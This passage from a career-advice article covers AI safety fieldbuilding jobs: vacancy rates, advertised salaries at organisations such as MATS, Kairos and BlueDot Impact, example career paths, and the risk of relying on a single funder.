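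Vacancies are fairly frequent. One of the interviewers searched four job boards for about five weeks in 2025 and found 25 generalist posts in AI safety that matched his skills, or about five a week. At that rate, a candidate can pick the two or three that fit best and spend longer on each application.

### What the jobs pay

Fieldbuilding pays well for non-profit work. Even Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator* job starts at $105,000. BlueDot Impact advertised up to $225,000 for a *Head of Operations* for an office due to open in San Francisco in early 2026.

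| Job | Place | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, generalist | Remote, outside the most expensive cities | $105,000 to $145,000 |
| Kairos, generalist | San Francisco Bay Area | Up to $200,000 |
| Kairos, programme manager or head of a team | Remote, outside the most expensive cities | $140,000 to $195,000 |
| Kairos, programme manager or head of a team | San Francisco Bay Area | Up to $270,000 |
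| MATS, research manager | Berkeley | $130,000 to $180,000 |
| MATS, research manager | London | £85,000 to £130,000 |
| MATS, programme manager | London | £75,000 to £130,000 |
| Constellation, programme coordinator | Berkeley | $105,000 to $133,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, head of operations | San Francisco | $150,000 to $225,000 |

These are advertised salaries, and actual offers may cluster at one end of the range. BlueDot also adds 10% of salary to a pension, which is worth $15,000 a year at the bottom of its salary range. Candidates from abroad may want to ask about visas first, since MATS could not sponsor one for the London programme manager role.

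Research usually pays more than fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours says the median technical role pays more, but gives no figures. Anthropic's research fellowship lasts only four months, but its $3,850 a week is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, more than MATS offers an experienced research manager in Berkeley. Fellowships for generalists also pay less than Astra, which is mostly for researchers. Generator's monthly stipend was $2,400 lower than Astra's, though Generator also covered housing.

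### How careers develop

Ryan Kidd went from a physics PhD to the MATS pilot, and then to co-leading the programme. MATS now trains about 300 fellows a year, so his job has become much bigger without a change of employer. Rachel Weinberg took a less direct path, from web development to running a conference and then founding The Curve.

An experienced professional may need an intermediate job before moving into AI safety. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi from 2012 to 2022, took a job in learning and evaluation in London in 2023, did some consulting, and later became an AI safety adviser. Evaluation was a sensible choice because charities and training programmes both need to know whether their work is having any effect.

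Other people combine programme work with research. Aris Richardson has done research at the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, and programme work at MATS and a student group in Berkeley. Constellation lists her as a research programme manager who is also finishing a PhD at RAND.

These people all succeeded, so their careers show that success is possible but not how likely it is. They also entered the field at different times. Kidd joined MATS when it had a handful of fellows, and someone who joins now will have more colleagues ahead of them for the top job.

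Promotion can still be quick, because growing organisations need managers. A MATS research manager can become a senior research manager, lead up to four others and earn up to $200,000 in Berkeley or £150,000 in London. New programme managers do a bit of everything before specialising, for example in selecting applicants or building software. But Kairos is advertising for team heads as well as junior staff, so it may fill some senior posts from outside.

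People who are promoted quickly can end up in charge of staff before they have learned how to manage. Joe Hajj, a Generator resident, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and found that most new managers had no training and learned by trial and error. He has written a curriculum and is testing workshops. An applicant can ask who would manage her, how many people that person has managed before, and what happened to the last person in the job.

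### Moving on

80,000 Hours says fieldbuilding gives people relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. Someone outside the field understands what working for a senator or publishing research involves, but may not know what an AI policy fellowship is or why organising one matters. Fieldbuilders also tend to learn a little about many subjects and have less finished work to show.

On the other hand, they meet a lot of people, usually at events where those people want to make contacts, and a good reputation spreads quickly in a small field. They also get practice at hiring, budgeting and running projects, which employers everywhere need. Chai and Asmare brought such skills into AI safety from other industries, and there is no obvious reason why people couldn't take them back. A programme manager can keep that option open by describing her work in terms outsiders understand. A university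 or start-up will learn more from "Ran a selection process for 2,000 applicants with a staff of three" than from the name of the fellowship.

80,000 Hours says people generally find it easier to move from direct work to fieldbuilding than the other way round. It offers no data, but the claim is plausible because many fieldbuilding employers value research experience, while research employers want to see research, which a fieldbuilder may not have done for several years. Some fieldbuilders do move into direct work. Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's student group and now works on alignment at OpenAI, and the founders of the University of British Columbia's group also went into direct work later. Students have an advantage in making this move because their degrees keep their technical skills current.

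Someone undecided and equally suited to research and fieldbuilding might start with research, since it leaves more options open. That reason is weaker if a good fieldbuilding job is available now and she would otherwise spend another year applying for fellowships. A fieldbuilder who may want to return to research should finish a small research project every year, preferably with a co-author who would recommend her.

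Depending on one funder is a more serious risk than having an obscure job title. Kairos's $50 million covers two years and comes entirely from Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the places where a Kairos employee might look for another job. Suppose each of five possible employers has a 10% chance of losing its funding in a given year. The chance that all five lose it is 1 in 100,000 if they have separate funders who decide independently, but could be close to 10% if they share one funder. So a fieldbuilder has more reason than most people to keep several months' savings and stay in touch with former colleagues outside the field. It also helps to ask, before accepting a job, how long the money will last and how much notice she would get.

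Founders take a bigger risk, because they may have nothing to go back to. Funders could insure them against their projects failing. For example, a funder could promise a founder on $125,000 a year another six months' pay if the project closes. If 30% of projects closed, this would cost an average of $18,750 per founder, less than a tenth of the smallest Project Tailwind grant. It would let people without savings take the risk, and could make it easier to close a failing project promptly. The funder would have to set the money aside at the start, or the insurance would disappear along with the grants. It would also have to prevent people from giving up too easily, perhaps by paying only those who publish an honest account of what they tried and why it didn't work.
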